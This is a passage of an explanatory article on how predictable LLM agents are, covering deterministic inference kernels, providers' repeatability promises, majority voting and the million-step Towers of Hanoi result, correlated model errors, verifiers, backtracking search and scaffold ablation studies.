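Thinking Machines Lab instead made the order of addition the same for every batch size, with what it calls batch-invariant kernels. The hardest part was attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens. A standard kernel might split the work for 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to share between cores, but it would choose a different number of pieces for a different batch. The lab fixed the size of the pieces. If the size is 256, for example, 1,000 tokens always make three full pieces and one of 232, however many requests there are. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

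The deterministic software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The lab had made little effort to optimise its code, but *CoRun* (2026) also reports that batch-invariant kernels can cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. It proposes padding batches to a fixed shape instead, so that most of the faster standard kernels give repeatable results.

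Developers of open-source serving software adopted the idea quickly. vLLM, the program that the lab had modified, gained a batch-invariant mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a deterministic mode for SGLang, a rival program. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether these modes work as their names suggest. They define inference as deterministic if, on a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator always give bit-for-bit identical raw scores for the next token.

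Their tests varied the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server read a long prompt, and whether the server reused stored results or recalculated them. They also compared the scores a model gave while writing a text with those it gave when reading the same text back. These last conditions are routine for an agent, because the scaffold keeps sending the growing history back to the model, and the server may have kept its earlier results or discarded them to free memory.

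The table gives the total number of matching comparisons out of 784 for each model. Where there are two numbers, Qin and colleagues tested two versions of the attention code.

| Serving software | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 784 and 784 | 209 and 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 784 and 402 | 291 and 338 |
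| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

So a mode that was exact for one model was far from exact for another. One cause of the mismatches on Gemma was a kernel whose method depended on the longest text in the batch. The effect on users is smaller than the table suggests, because a small difference in the scores usually doesn't change which token is chosen. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug.

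Vosti, their own serving program, selects its kernels in advance and never changes them in response to load. A computer-checked proof shows that batching and reusing stored results cannot alter the scores if the compiler, the GPU and a few other components work as assumed. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than either program's default mode. So far it runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Many of the largest models, including the one in the Feynman test, are of this type.

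This is strong evidence against the premise that a model's randomness can't be removed. Engineers have eliminated run-to-run variation for some models, and the main obstacles for others seem to be cost and engineering effort. But they did this in the serving software, underneath the scaffold, so a developer who can change only the scaffold has to rely on whoever runs the model.

### What the major providers promise

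Most developers rent a model through an API and cannot choose its kernels. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic" and promises only a best effort to repeat a response when the user fixes the seed. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs for a fixed seed. Each response includes a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when OpenAI alters its systems. OpenAI warns of a small chance that responses will differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint match, and attributes this to "the inherent non-determinism of our models". Thinking Machines Lab's results suggest that the cause is the serving software rather than anything inherent in a model. Microsoft, which also sells API access to models, calls some variation "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft,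 Anthropic and Cohere do not promise lasting, exact repeatability.

Developers are also losing the settings that used to reduce variation, on OpenAI's models as well as Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread among OpenAI's customers, the company's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts them when its reasoning is off. OpenAI does not let developers switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so if the pattern holds, they cannot set its temperature. In another thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer reports that OpenAI is phasing out the seed in one of its interfaces and does not offer it in a newer one. Both threads are users' accounts rather than company policy.

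### Repeatable is not the same as foreseeable

If the shop ran its refund agent on its own server with exact repeatability, that would remove run-to-run variation but not prompt sensitivity. Temperature zero can even increase the difference between wordings. Suppose that for one wording the model gives the card refund a probability of 51% and store credit 49%, and for another wording the reverse. With sampling, both groups of customers would get a mixture of refunds and credit. At temperature zero, everyone who uses the first wording gets a card refund and everyone who uses the second gets store credit. A tester who ran the first wording ten times would see ten card refunds and no sign that the decision was close. Some APIs can return the probabilities of the leading tokens, which would help to reveal how close it was. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues,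 2026) measures consistency between runs and robustness to rewording separately.

Repeatability also does not, by itself, let anyone predict how an agent will handle a message it has never received. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a 256-bit number, is perfectly repeatable, but there is no known practical way to predict its output except by running it. Language models are far more regular than that, and a tester can often guess how one will handle a message similar to those already tested. But the guess depends on similar inputs leading to similar actions, which repeatability does not ensure. Repeatability does not make the actions correct either. If a repeatable refund agent fails to apply the free postage it promised, it will make the same mistake in every replay. Qin and colleagues point out that even a program that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism.

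In daily use, an agent rarely gets exactly the same input twice. Customers have different names and order numbers, and the date changes. A search tool may return a new web page, or a database may show that an item is now out of stock. Even a new timestamp in a tool's reply changes the model's input and can change the rest of the trajectory. No kernel can prevent this, because the input itself is different.

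Repeatability is therefore most useful when something has gone wrong. If the shop has logged the customer's messages, every tool result, the seed and the exact software version, it can replay a mistaken store credit and find where the agent miscounted the days. It can then change the instructions and rerun the case, knowing that any difference comes from the change and not from chance. The replay should use the logged tool results rather than the live tools, since the customer's records will have changed and a live refund tool could pay out again.

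## Formal results on voting, checking and retrying

Even rare errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error, and practically no chance of completing a million. The strongest case for scaffolds is that they can make errors at each step rare enough that even a million-step task will probably succeed.

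The 37% figure assumes that any single error ruins the task and that errors occur at random steps. But agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. Their errors may also cluster, as with the agent in the pass^k table that fails the same 10% of tasks every time. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) replayed coding agents' runs from selected points and found that the uncertainty lay mainly in the task rather than in particular steps. The calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that repair mistakes or whose errors cluster, and overestimates it for agents whose early errors make later ones more likely.

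### Voting until one answer leads

A scaffold can run the model several times on the same step and act on the most common answer. This method is called self-consistency when the number of runs is fixed. A variant keeps sampling until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, so easy steps finish quickly and contested ones get more votes.

Suppose that only two answers ever appear and that each vote is right with probability *p*. The right answer can win by *k* votes to 0, by *k* + 1 to 1, and so on. Each winning sequence of votes has a mirror image, in which every right vote becomes a wrong one and vice versa. The winning sequence always has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and as a probability they come to

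1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

At *p* = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds of a correct decision to 99^3, or 970,299 to 1. A task of 1,048,575 steps would still have about one wrong decision on average, and about a 34% chance of having none. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect run to about 99%. Increasing the lead from three to four therefore makes errors 99 times rarer and adds only about one model call per step.

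For the refund agent, which wrongly gives store credit in one run out of ten, requiring a lead of three votes would cut the error rate to one in 730 and would take just under four runs per customer on average. The scaffold has to count the votes before it executes any of the tool calls, or the customer could get several refunds.

If *p* is above one half, a large enough *k* makes the failure rate as low as the designer wants, though never zero. The number of votes needed depends heavily on *p*. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error, a model with *p* = 0.99 needs a lead of *k* = 4 and about 4 votes per step, while a model with *p* = 0.6 needs *k* = 40 and about 200 votes per step.

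Below one half, voting does harm. The table gives the chance that the right answer wins.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 1.7% |

If a million-step task contains one step with *p* = 0.4, a lead of three votes limits the chance of overall success to 23%, even if every other step is perfect, and a larger lead lowers the limit further.

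Voting therefore makes a decision more repeatable whether or not it is right. It can also increase prompt sensitivity, much as temperature zero can. Suppose the refund agent makes the right decision 60% of the time for customers who use one wording and 40% of the time for customers who use another. Voting until one decision leads by three votes changes these rates to 77% and 23%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 54.

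Votes also have to be comparable. The scaffold can count decisions for "card" and "credit", but ten runs will probably produce ten different emails explaining the decision. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) lists this problem among the known limits of majority voting, along with worse results on hard tasks.

### A million steps without an error

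Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this kind of voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond about eight disks when they worked alone.

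The system, MAKER, uses a new model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold puts the winning reply into the next prompt. Nothing else carries over, so the context never grows.

The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. On replies of normal length its error rate was around one in a thousand, so a lead of three votes was enough for a projected 95% chance of a perfect run. The first vote on each step used temperature zero and the others 0.1. The scaffold discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were often signs of confused reasoning. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

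This took at least three model calls per step, or more than 3.1 million in total. Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of steps and used it to project the cost of the whole task. Choosing GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. Some of those models made fewer errors and so needed fewer votes, but their higher prices outweighed that saving.

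Giving each call only one move was essential. If a model that gets each move right 99% of the time had to write 1,000 moves per call, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the scaffold would need a huge number of samples to find matching replies. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. With one step per call, it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

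#### What the designers supplied

The prompt contained a complete procedure for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A programmer could write this procedure in a few lines of code, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out clear instructions over a long task, separately from whether it can devise a strategy. Cognizant accurately describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers defined the steps in advance and knew the right answer to each one, so they could measure *p* directly.

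In a smaller experiment on multiplying two large numbers, the model itself proposed ways to split each problem into simpler ones, and votes were used to choose among the proposals as well as the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. So voting can work for some of the planning too, though multiplication is another task with one right answer and a well-known method.

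Success also depended on losing no information between steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that in a million-step task, the loss at each handoff has to be around one in a million or smaller, no matter how good the voting is. The Hanoi system meets this requirement because the next call needs only the position of the disks and the last move. A conversation with a customer has no such compact description. If the scaffold passes on a summary, and one summary in 10,000 omits something essential, such as a promise of free postage, about 10% of thousand-step tasks will fail for this reason alone. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that the losses can also build up, because each later summary works from material that earlier ones have reduced. A single agent that keeps its own records avoids these handoffs, but its context grows with the task.

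#### Whether this refutes Perrier and Bennett

The result is consistent with the strict form of Perrier and Bennett's thesis. The vote can still be wrong whenever *p* is below 1, and Perrier and Bennett accept that a scaffold can make errors rarer. But where the conditions hold, making errors rarer is almost the same in practice as eliminating them. Meyerson and colleagues treat unpredictable components as a normal engineering problem. They compare voting to error correction in ordinary computers, where bits flip all the time but programs can treat the machine as deterministic.

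The comparison between voting and error-correcting codes is weak because voting has no built-in rule for detecting errors. An error-correcting code specifies how the stored bits should relate to one another, so a decoder can detect a violation without knowing what the message means. A vote among model outputs relies on the right answer being the most common one, which depends on the model and the question, and the scaffold cannot guarantee it.

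The experiment also fits the conjecture that making agents more stable narrows the range of tasks they can do. Every call had exactly one acceptable answer, and the designers had removed every decision that called for judgement. Meyerson and colleagues expect that more creative steps, such as devising a strategy, may involve uncertainty that cannot be reduced. The million-step result is therefore good evidence that scaffolds can make agents execute a known procedure reliably, but weak evidence about agents that have to work out what to do.

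### When the votes share a mistake

The formula uses the same *p* for every step, but a model's average accuracy can hide a few very hard steps. A model could average 99% by being right 99.6% of the time on most steps and 40% of the time on one step in a hundred. A million-step task would then include about 10,000 steps on which voting makes errors more likely, and the model would have no realistic chance of completing it.

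Meyerson and colleagues looked for steps that a model repeatedly gets wrong by running GPT-4.1-mini twice, independently, on 10,000 sampled steps. It got no step wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were mostly random. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. Discarding long and badly formatted replies helped mainly by removing some of these shared errors.

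One step, number 10,241, took 18 votes. In two of the published replies, the model misidentified the bottom disk on one peg as the top one and so chose the same illegal move. But it wrote down the resulting position differently each time, so the scaffold counted the replies as separate answers. If the positions had matched, both votes would have gone to the same wrong answer, making it harder to outvote. This is why *p* > 0.5 is a worst-case condition. If wrong votes are spread over many answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes.

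Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the votes are less likely to share the same error. If a particular phrasing confuses the model, rewording turns prompt sensitivity into run-to-run variation, which voting can reduce. Rewording will not help if the model misunderstands the question however it is phrased.

#### Using different models

Polling several models may not give independent votes, because different models often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so random guessing would have put about 23% of the models on the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

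*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large collections of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. If that pattern continues, models will become less useful for catching one another's mistakes as they become more accurate.

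When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model was right. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

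Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% for three independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, but this applies to human forecasters too.

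None of these studies tested agents, and multiple-choice questions give models few wrong answers to choose from. Agents' errors may overlap less when there are many possible actions. Still, a designer using the voting formula has to measure how often models fail together on the actual task, because this can't be calculated from an average error rate.

Long agent runs are also hard to count as votes, since each combines many observations and inferences. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) instead has a model compare several runs and combine their results. The model's instructions are to "count evidence, not trajectories", so one run that looked up the delivery date should outweigh five that guessed it. Unlike voting, this method depends on how well a model judges the evidence.

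### Sound verifiers

A verifier is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. It can examine the answer itself, whereas a vote measures how popular the answer is. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes this distinction, classing MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy" and contrasting it with sound local checks.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that fails its test. One example is a program that checks whether moves in the Towers of Hanoi are legal. At step 10,241, it would have rejected both wrong replies without any voting. But soundness guarantees only that accepted outputs pass the test, so the program would also have accepted a legal move that did not follow the procedure, such as moving the smallest disk twice in a row.

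*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) is an early proposal for building planning systems around such checks. It argues that language models cannot plan reliably or check their own plans, but are good at suggesting candidates. A language model therefore proposes plans, and external verifiers use an explicit model of the task to decide whether each plan is correct. The verifiers guarantee any plan that passes, even though an unpredictable model wrote it.

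A scaffold that executes only plans accepted by a sound verifier comes closer than voting to a counterexample to Perrier and Bennett. Like the refund tool that reads the delivery date itself, it makes one kind of error impossible, no matter how often the model errs or whether its errors are correlated.

The guarantee does not cover finding a good plan. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, 20 attempts will produce at least one acceptable plan about 99% of the time. If the chance is zero, no number of attempts will help. With a sound verifier, the agent therefore fails by not acting rather than by acting wrongly. This may suit the refund shop, since the scaffold can pass a case to a person when every attempt fails. Runs may also still differ in which acceptable plan they produce and in how many attempts they take, perhaps two one day and fifteen the next.

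Sound verifiers are rare outside formal domains. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of proof checkers, which guarantee that any proof they pass is correct, but note that most tasks have nothing comparable. The shop can write a sound check for "the refund goes to the card if delivery was at most 30 days ago", but would struggle to write one for "the reply answers the customer's question".

### Imperfect verifiers and the ceiling on retrying

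Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong output, which is called a false positive. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are correct and pass the check, 10% are wrong but pass, and 60% fail. If the scaffold retries until an output passes, it will almost certainly accept one within ten attempts, but the chance that this output is correct is 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. Allowing a hundred more attempts would not change that figure, because retrying does not change the share of passing outputs that are correct.

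Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked accepted programs against much more extensive hidden tests. On HumanEval, they drew at least 200 attempts per problem from each model. Wrongly accepted programs typically failed on unusual inputs or ran too slowly. In one problem, the program had to pick the positive numbers from a list. One accepted solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests included only whole numbers.

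Models with lower single-attempt accuracy produced more false positives, and the relationship was nearly linear. As a result, several of them could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models are now old, but the ceiling on accuracy follows from the arithmetic and applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers. Its height depends on the verifier, and much of the effect came from problems with especially poor tests.

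More retries can even make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty, then calculated the best number of attempts, ignoring compute costs. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning that the model should not attempt the problem at all. This happens because models solve easy problems within a few attempts, and the remaining problems are mostly hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be a false positive.

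This is relevant to scaffolds that ask one model to check another's work, because the checking model is an imperfect verifier. The findings on shared errors suggest that it may accept the same mistakes that the first model tends to make. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, so their results don't show how tests written by models would compare.

### Returning to an earlier step

Retrying a whole task repeats the steps that went well. A scaffold can instead backtrack, saving the agent's state at several points and returning to one of them when something goes wrong. This can save a lot of computation. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, and a scorer that always recognises a correct result. A single run succeeds about 11% of the time. Sixteen complete runs include at least one success about 84% of the time. Trying each step up to three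 times succeeds about 92% of the time, with at most three times as many step attempts as a single run.

*EnCompass* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Asari AI, Caltech and MIT that makes such searches easier to program. The programmer writes the agent as if every model call gave a good answer, then marks the unreliable points as "branchpoints" and adds instructions that record a score. The tool saves the program's state at each branchpoint, so it can resume from any saved state, sample a different continuation and keep the path with the best score. Saved states can also share a record of earlier attempts, so a retry can use feedback on what went wrong.

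The same annotated program can run under different search strategies. One makes several complete runs and keeps the best. Another repeats each step and keeps the best result before going on. Beam search falls between them, keeping a few of the best partial runs at each stage and extending each in several ways. Keeping several partial runs reduces the risk from imperfect scoring. If the scorer misses an error at step 2, a search that kept only one path has to build on that error, but a beam search may still have a path without it.

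In the main case study, an agent translated collections of Java code into Python. Adding the search took 75 lines of code with EnCompass and 423 without it, and beam search did better than the simpler strategies. The size of the improvement is unclear because the universities report it differently. Caltech reports that accuracy rose from 15% to 40%, which would mean the agent still failed more often than it succeeded. MIT News' *Helping AI agents search to get the best results* describes a boost of 15 to 40 percent across five code collections, with 16 times as many model calls. Asari AI funded the work, and one of the researchers has a financial interest in the company. In a smaller case study, on visual puzzles, a more elaborate search did no better than making several complete runs.

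EnCompass suits agents in which a program sets the sequence of steps. MIT News notes that it is less applicable when the model decides everything. For such agents, *TreeFlex* (2026) lets the model choose which saved state to return to. In programming tasks, the scaffold then restores both the code and the model's text from that point, unless it had to shorten the text to fit the context window. Because the model's choice is sampled, the search can differ from run to run in a way that a fixed search program would not.

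Backtracking also requires actions that the scaffold can undo. Restoring a folder of code is easy, but the refund agent cannot unsend an email, and recovering a payment may need the customer's cooperation. Planning researchers dealt with this problem before language-model agents existed. *SmartPM* (2018), a system for managing changing work processes, uses a programming language that can look ahead and take a step only if the rest of the program can still finish successfully.

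Looking ahead requires a reliable prediction of what each action will do. In *Schema* (2026), the agent writes its own simulator, a program that predicts how its surroundings will respond, and searches for a plan inside it without taking real actions. The scaffold then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a result differs from the prediction. A mistake in the simulator can still cause one wrong action before the scaffold detects it, and for a refund agent that action could be a payment.

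## Experiments that switch scaffold components on and off

Formulas can predict how much voting and sound checks will help, but nobody can calculate this for most other parts of a scaffold, such as an instruction to plan or a page of notes. Researchers measure the effect of these parts by ablation, which means removing one part, keeping the model and tasks the same, and comparing the scores. Simple mistakes can invalidate the comparison. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports that one memory module had been storing records that nothing read, so every earlier comparison of agents with and without memory had in fact compared two sets of agents without it.

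Nearly all of these experiments measure average scores, and a higher average can come with more variation or with less. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance of a single run's result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. Suppose a new scaffold raises the refund agent's success rate on damaged goods from 5% to 50%. The shop is better off, but its staff can no longer predict the result of a run, whereas at 5% they could expect nearly every run to fail. If a further change raises the rate from 50% to 95%, the agent becomes better and more predictable.

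### Five components in 32 combinations

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each was a short block of text in the model's instructions. The planning block told the model to consider, before each action, what it still needed to know and how to find it. The reflection block told it to check after each result whether it was closer to an answer. The memory block told it to keep track of confirmed facts but provided no external storage.

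The agents answered 100 questions from each of two tests, HotpotQA and GSM8K, with at most four steps per question and a temperature of 0.1. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, and the score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the score is the share of correct answers.

| Model and test | Tools only | Best combination | All five | Seeds |
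|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.233 | 0.233 (tools only) | 0.177 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.43 (tools, structured reasoning, reflection) | 0.24 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.441 (tools, reflection) | 0.372 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 0.396 | 0.398 (all five) | 0.398 | 1 |

On HotpotQA, the smaller Llama model did better with tools alone than with all the components in eight of the ten seeds. The average gap was 0.056, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.102. Adding only reflection to the tools also hurt, while adding only planning or only memory made little difference. On GSM8K, reflection helped. In the published results, tools plus reflection scored 0.33, against 0.22 for tools alone. This contradicts Liu's claim that a developer who added components to the tools one at a time would have given up immediately on GSM8K because every addition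 made things worse.

The study's largest effect, that of tools on HotpotQA, is partly an artefact. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, but the tools block also contained the command for submitting an answer, as Liu acknowledges. So agents without tools had no set way to submit an answer.

The differences nearly vanished with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores ranged only from 0.395 to 0.398. Liu takes this as a sign that more capable models tolerate unnecessary components, but also reports that adding memory to one combination lowered Haiku's score by 5%, which is hard to reconcile with that narrow range. Similar average scores also don't show that the agents behaved alike. All the models in the study are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the gap for the larger Llama model was not statistically significant.

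#### What the seeds varied

The standard deviation across the ten HotpotQA seeds was 0.039 for tools alone and 0.049 for all five components. Liu does not specify what changed from seed to seed. A seed could determine the random draws when the model generates text, the choice of the 100 questions, or both. The figures therefore may not measure the agents' unpredictability, and they don't establish that the bigger scaffold is less steady.

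Simple arithmetic suggests that the variation came mainly from the choice of questions. If an agent scores either 0 or 1 on each question and averages 0.233, its average score across fresh random samples of 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.042, even if it would answer any given question identically every time. Rerunning the same 100 questions could produce that much variation only if the agent had roughly the same 23% chance of success on every question. That is implausible, because some questions are much easier than others and most answers should hardly change at a temperature of 0.1.

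The standard deviations therefore probably reflect the random choice of questions, and they are a poor measure of run-to-run variation. With only ten seeds, the difference between 0.039 and 0.049 could also easily be due to chance.

#### Rewording the scaffold

Liu tested one kind of prompt sensitivity by writing the component blocks in three versions with the same meaning. Tools alone beat all five components together in every version, by 3%, 20% and 13%. But the ranking of the six combinations tested changed a lot between versions, with rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order. Some reshuffling is expected when several combinations have nearly equal scores. The order of the blocks also mattered in a preliminary test of planning with tools, where the best order scored 62% higher than the worst.

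These results support one of Perrier and Bennett's claims, that a text component added to make the agent steadier also gives it a new way to vary, because the model can be sensitive to the component's wording.

### Components that suit each other, and the model

Whether a component helps can depend on the rest of the scaffold. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that lets researchers swap one module without rewriting the others. Its main test, DeliveryBench, simulates a courier working in a city and scores the agent by hourly profit.

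Running on GPT-5 mini, an agent that wrote a thought before each action made a profit of 8.54 with a simple memory and 30.67 with MemoryBank, which stores raw records along with summaries and general lessons. The same change in memory raised the profit of an agent that planned before acting from 6.18 to 26.78, but an agent that used plain chain-of-thought reasoning gained less. Chen and colleagues conclude that planning benefits more from distilled lessons than from raw records of past steps. They report each profit as an average over three runs and don't give the spread.

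In this study, reflection meant having the model criticise and revise its proposed action before the scaffold carried it out. It helped a lot when the reasoning and memory modules were a poor match, but only a little when they already worked well together. One agent kept sending invalid commands for packing its delivery bag. With reflection, it inspected the bag, found the missing information and sent valid commands. Catching errors like this before they spread could plausibly make runs more alike, but the published profits aren't enough to confirm that.

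A component can also fit poorly with how the model was trained. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the delivery task. The trained model earned 5.80 with the basic scaffold, but only 4.03 to 5.02 when they added thoughts before actions and one of three richer memories. They trained another copy that had to summarise its history every eight actions. This copy earned 5.48 with the basic scaffold and 6.57 to 8.27 with the same additions, presumably because it had learned to work from condensed notes.

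Studies of longer tasks find larger benefits from scaffolds than Liu did. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces and dissects published biology software. Merging its separate planner and executor into one agent cut its success rate from 88.9% to 65.4%. Planning was harmful on average in Liu's experiment, but the two results are compatible because Liu tested a planning sentence in the prompt rather than a separate planner.

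*YouRA* (2026) contrasts with the flat results on Haiku. Removing its research agent's tools, reflection or persistent record lowered the agent's overall score across ten research tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5. A panel of language models did the scoring, so some of the difference may reflect the judges' preferences. Still, capable models seem to benefit from some scaffolds. The Haiku results may be flat because short factual questions leave little for a scaffold to improve.

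#### One small model in three roles

A scaffold can also use the same model for several jobs. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model they left unchanged. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 457 API operations. On its own, the model often lost passwords and access codes, or repeated the same failed step. In the scaffold, one copy summarised the history while preserving such details, and another chose the next action. A third corrected the code without seeing the conversation, to stop the model repeating failed steps.

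The success rate rose from 5.4% to 8.9% at full precision (from nine to fifteen of 168 tasks), and from 3.0% to 5.9% with compressed weights and a longer context window (from five to ten). McClendon and colleagues ran each task once, at temperature zero with one fixed seed, so the experiment doesn't measure run-to-run variation.

However, they cite results from other researchers who ran the same model on AppWorld four times per task, without a memory module. The agent succeeded on 15% of runs on average, but it solved 33% of tasks at least once. The two figures would have been equal if it had solved the same tasks every time, and the second would have been about 48% if every task had had the same 15% chance of success. So the agent solved a substantial share of tasks on some runs but failed them on others.

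McClendon and colleagues attribute the gap between these figures and their own 5.4% to the larger number of attempts. That can explain the 33%, but not the 15%, which is an average over single runs. The other researchers probably used a different scaffold, context length or sampling setting. If so, details that neither team was studying made a bigger difference than the three-role scaffold.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

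Instructions to think first are the easiest scaffold component to add, but their effects are inconsistent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, which simulates service desks, on 15 shop tasks. The scaffold in which the model writes a thought before each action was the worst for all three models tested. GPT-4o solved 40% of the tasks with it and 67% with ordinary tool calls. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found on the same benchmark that writing a thought first was better than writing only the action. Fifteen tasks, run once each, are too few to overturn that finding, since the 27-point difference is only four tasks.

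*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a larger experiment that varied the wording of such instructions and repeated every run three times. Asking the model to consider several approaches, think deeply or be completely certain made it write more reasoning in all four wordings of each request and on all three models, but the size of the increase varied widely. A concise request for several approaches tripled the amount of reasoning, while a verbose one multiplied it by 6.7.

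A developer who adds such an instruction can therefore predict that the agent will write more, but not how much more. These figures measure the amount of reasoning, not the final answers. But given Yuan and colleagues' results on long reasoning, an instruction meant to make an agent more careful could also make its runs diverge more.

### One model in eight scaffolds

A researcher can also run the same model in several complete scaffolds, rather than removing parts from one. DeepSeek (2026) did this in its September report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, testing one set of weights in eight scaffold configurations with the same tasks and sampling settings. Few other comparisons of this kind use a current large model. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

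| Scaffold | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The two highest-scoring configurations on each test give the model a single tool, which runs shell commands. DeepSeek Harness in its Standard mode, which offers 26 tools at the start, scored lower. As in Liu's experiment, more components did not mean better results, though these scaffolds also differ in their prompts and how they manage the context.

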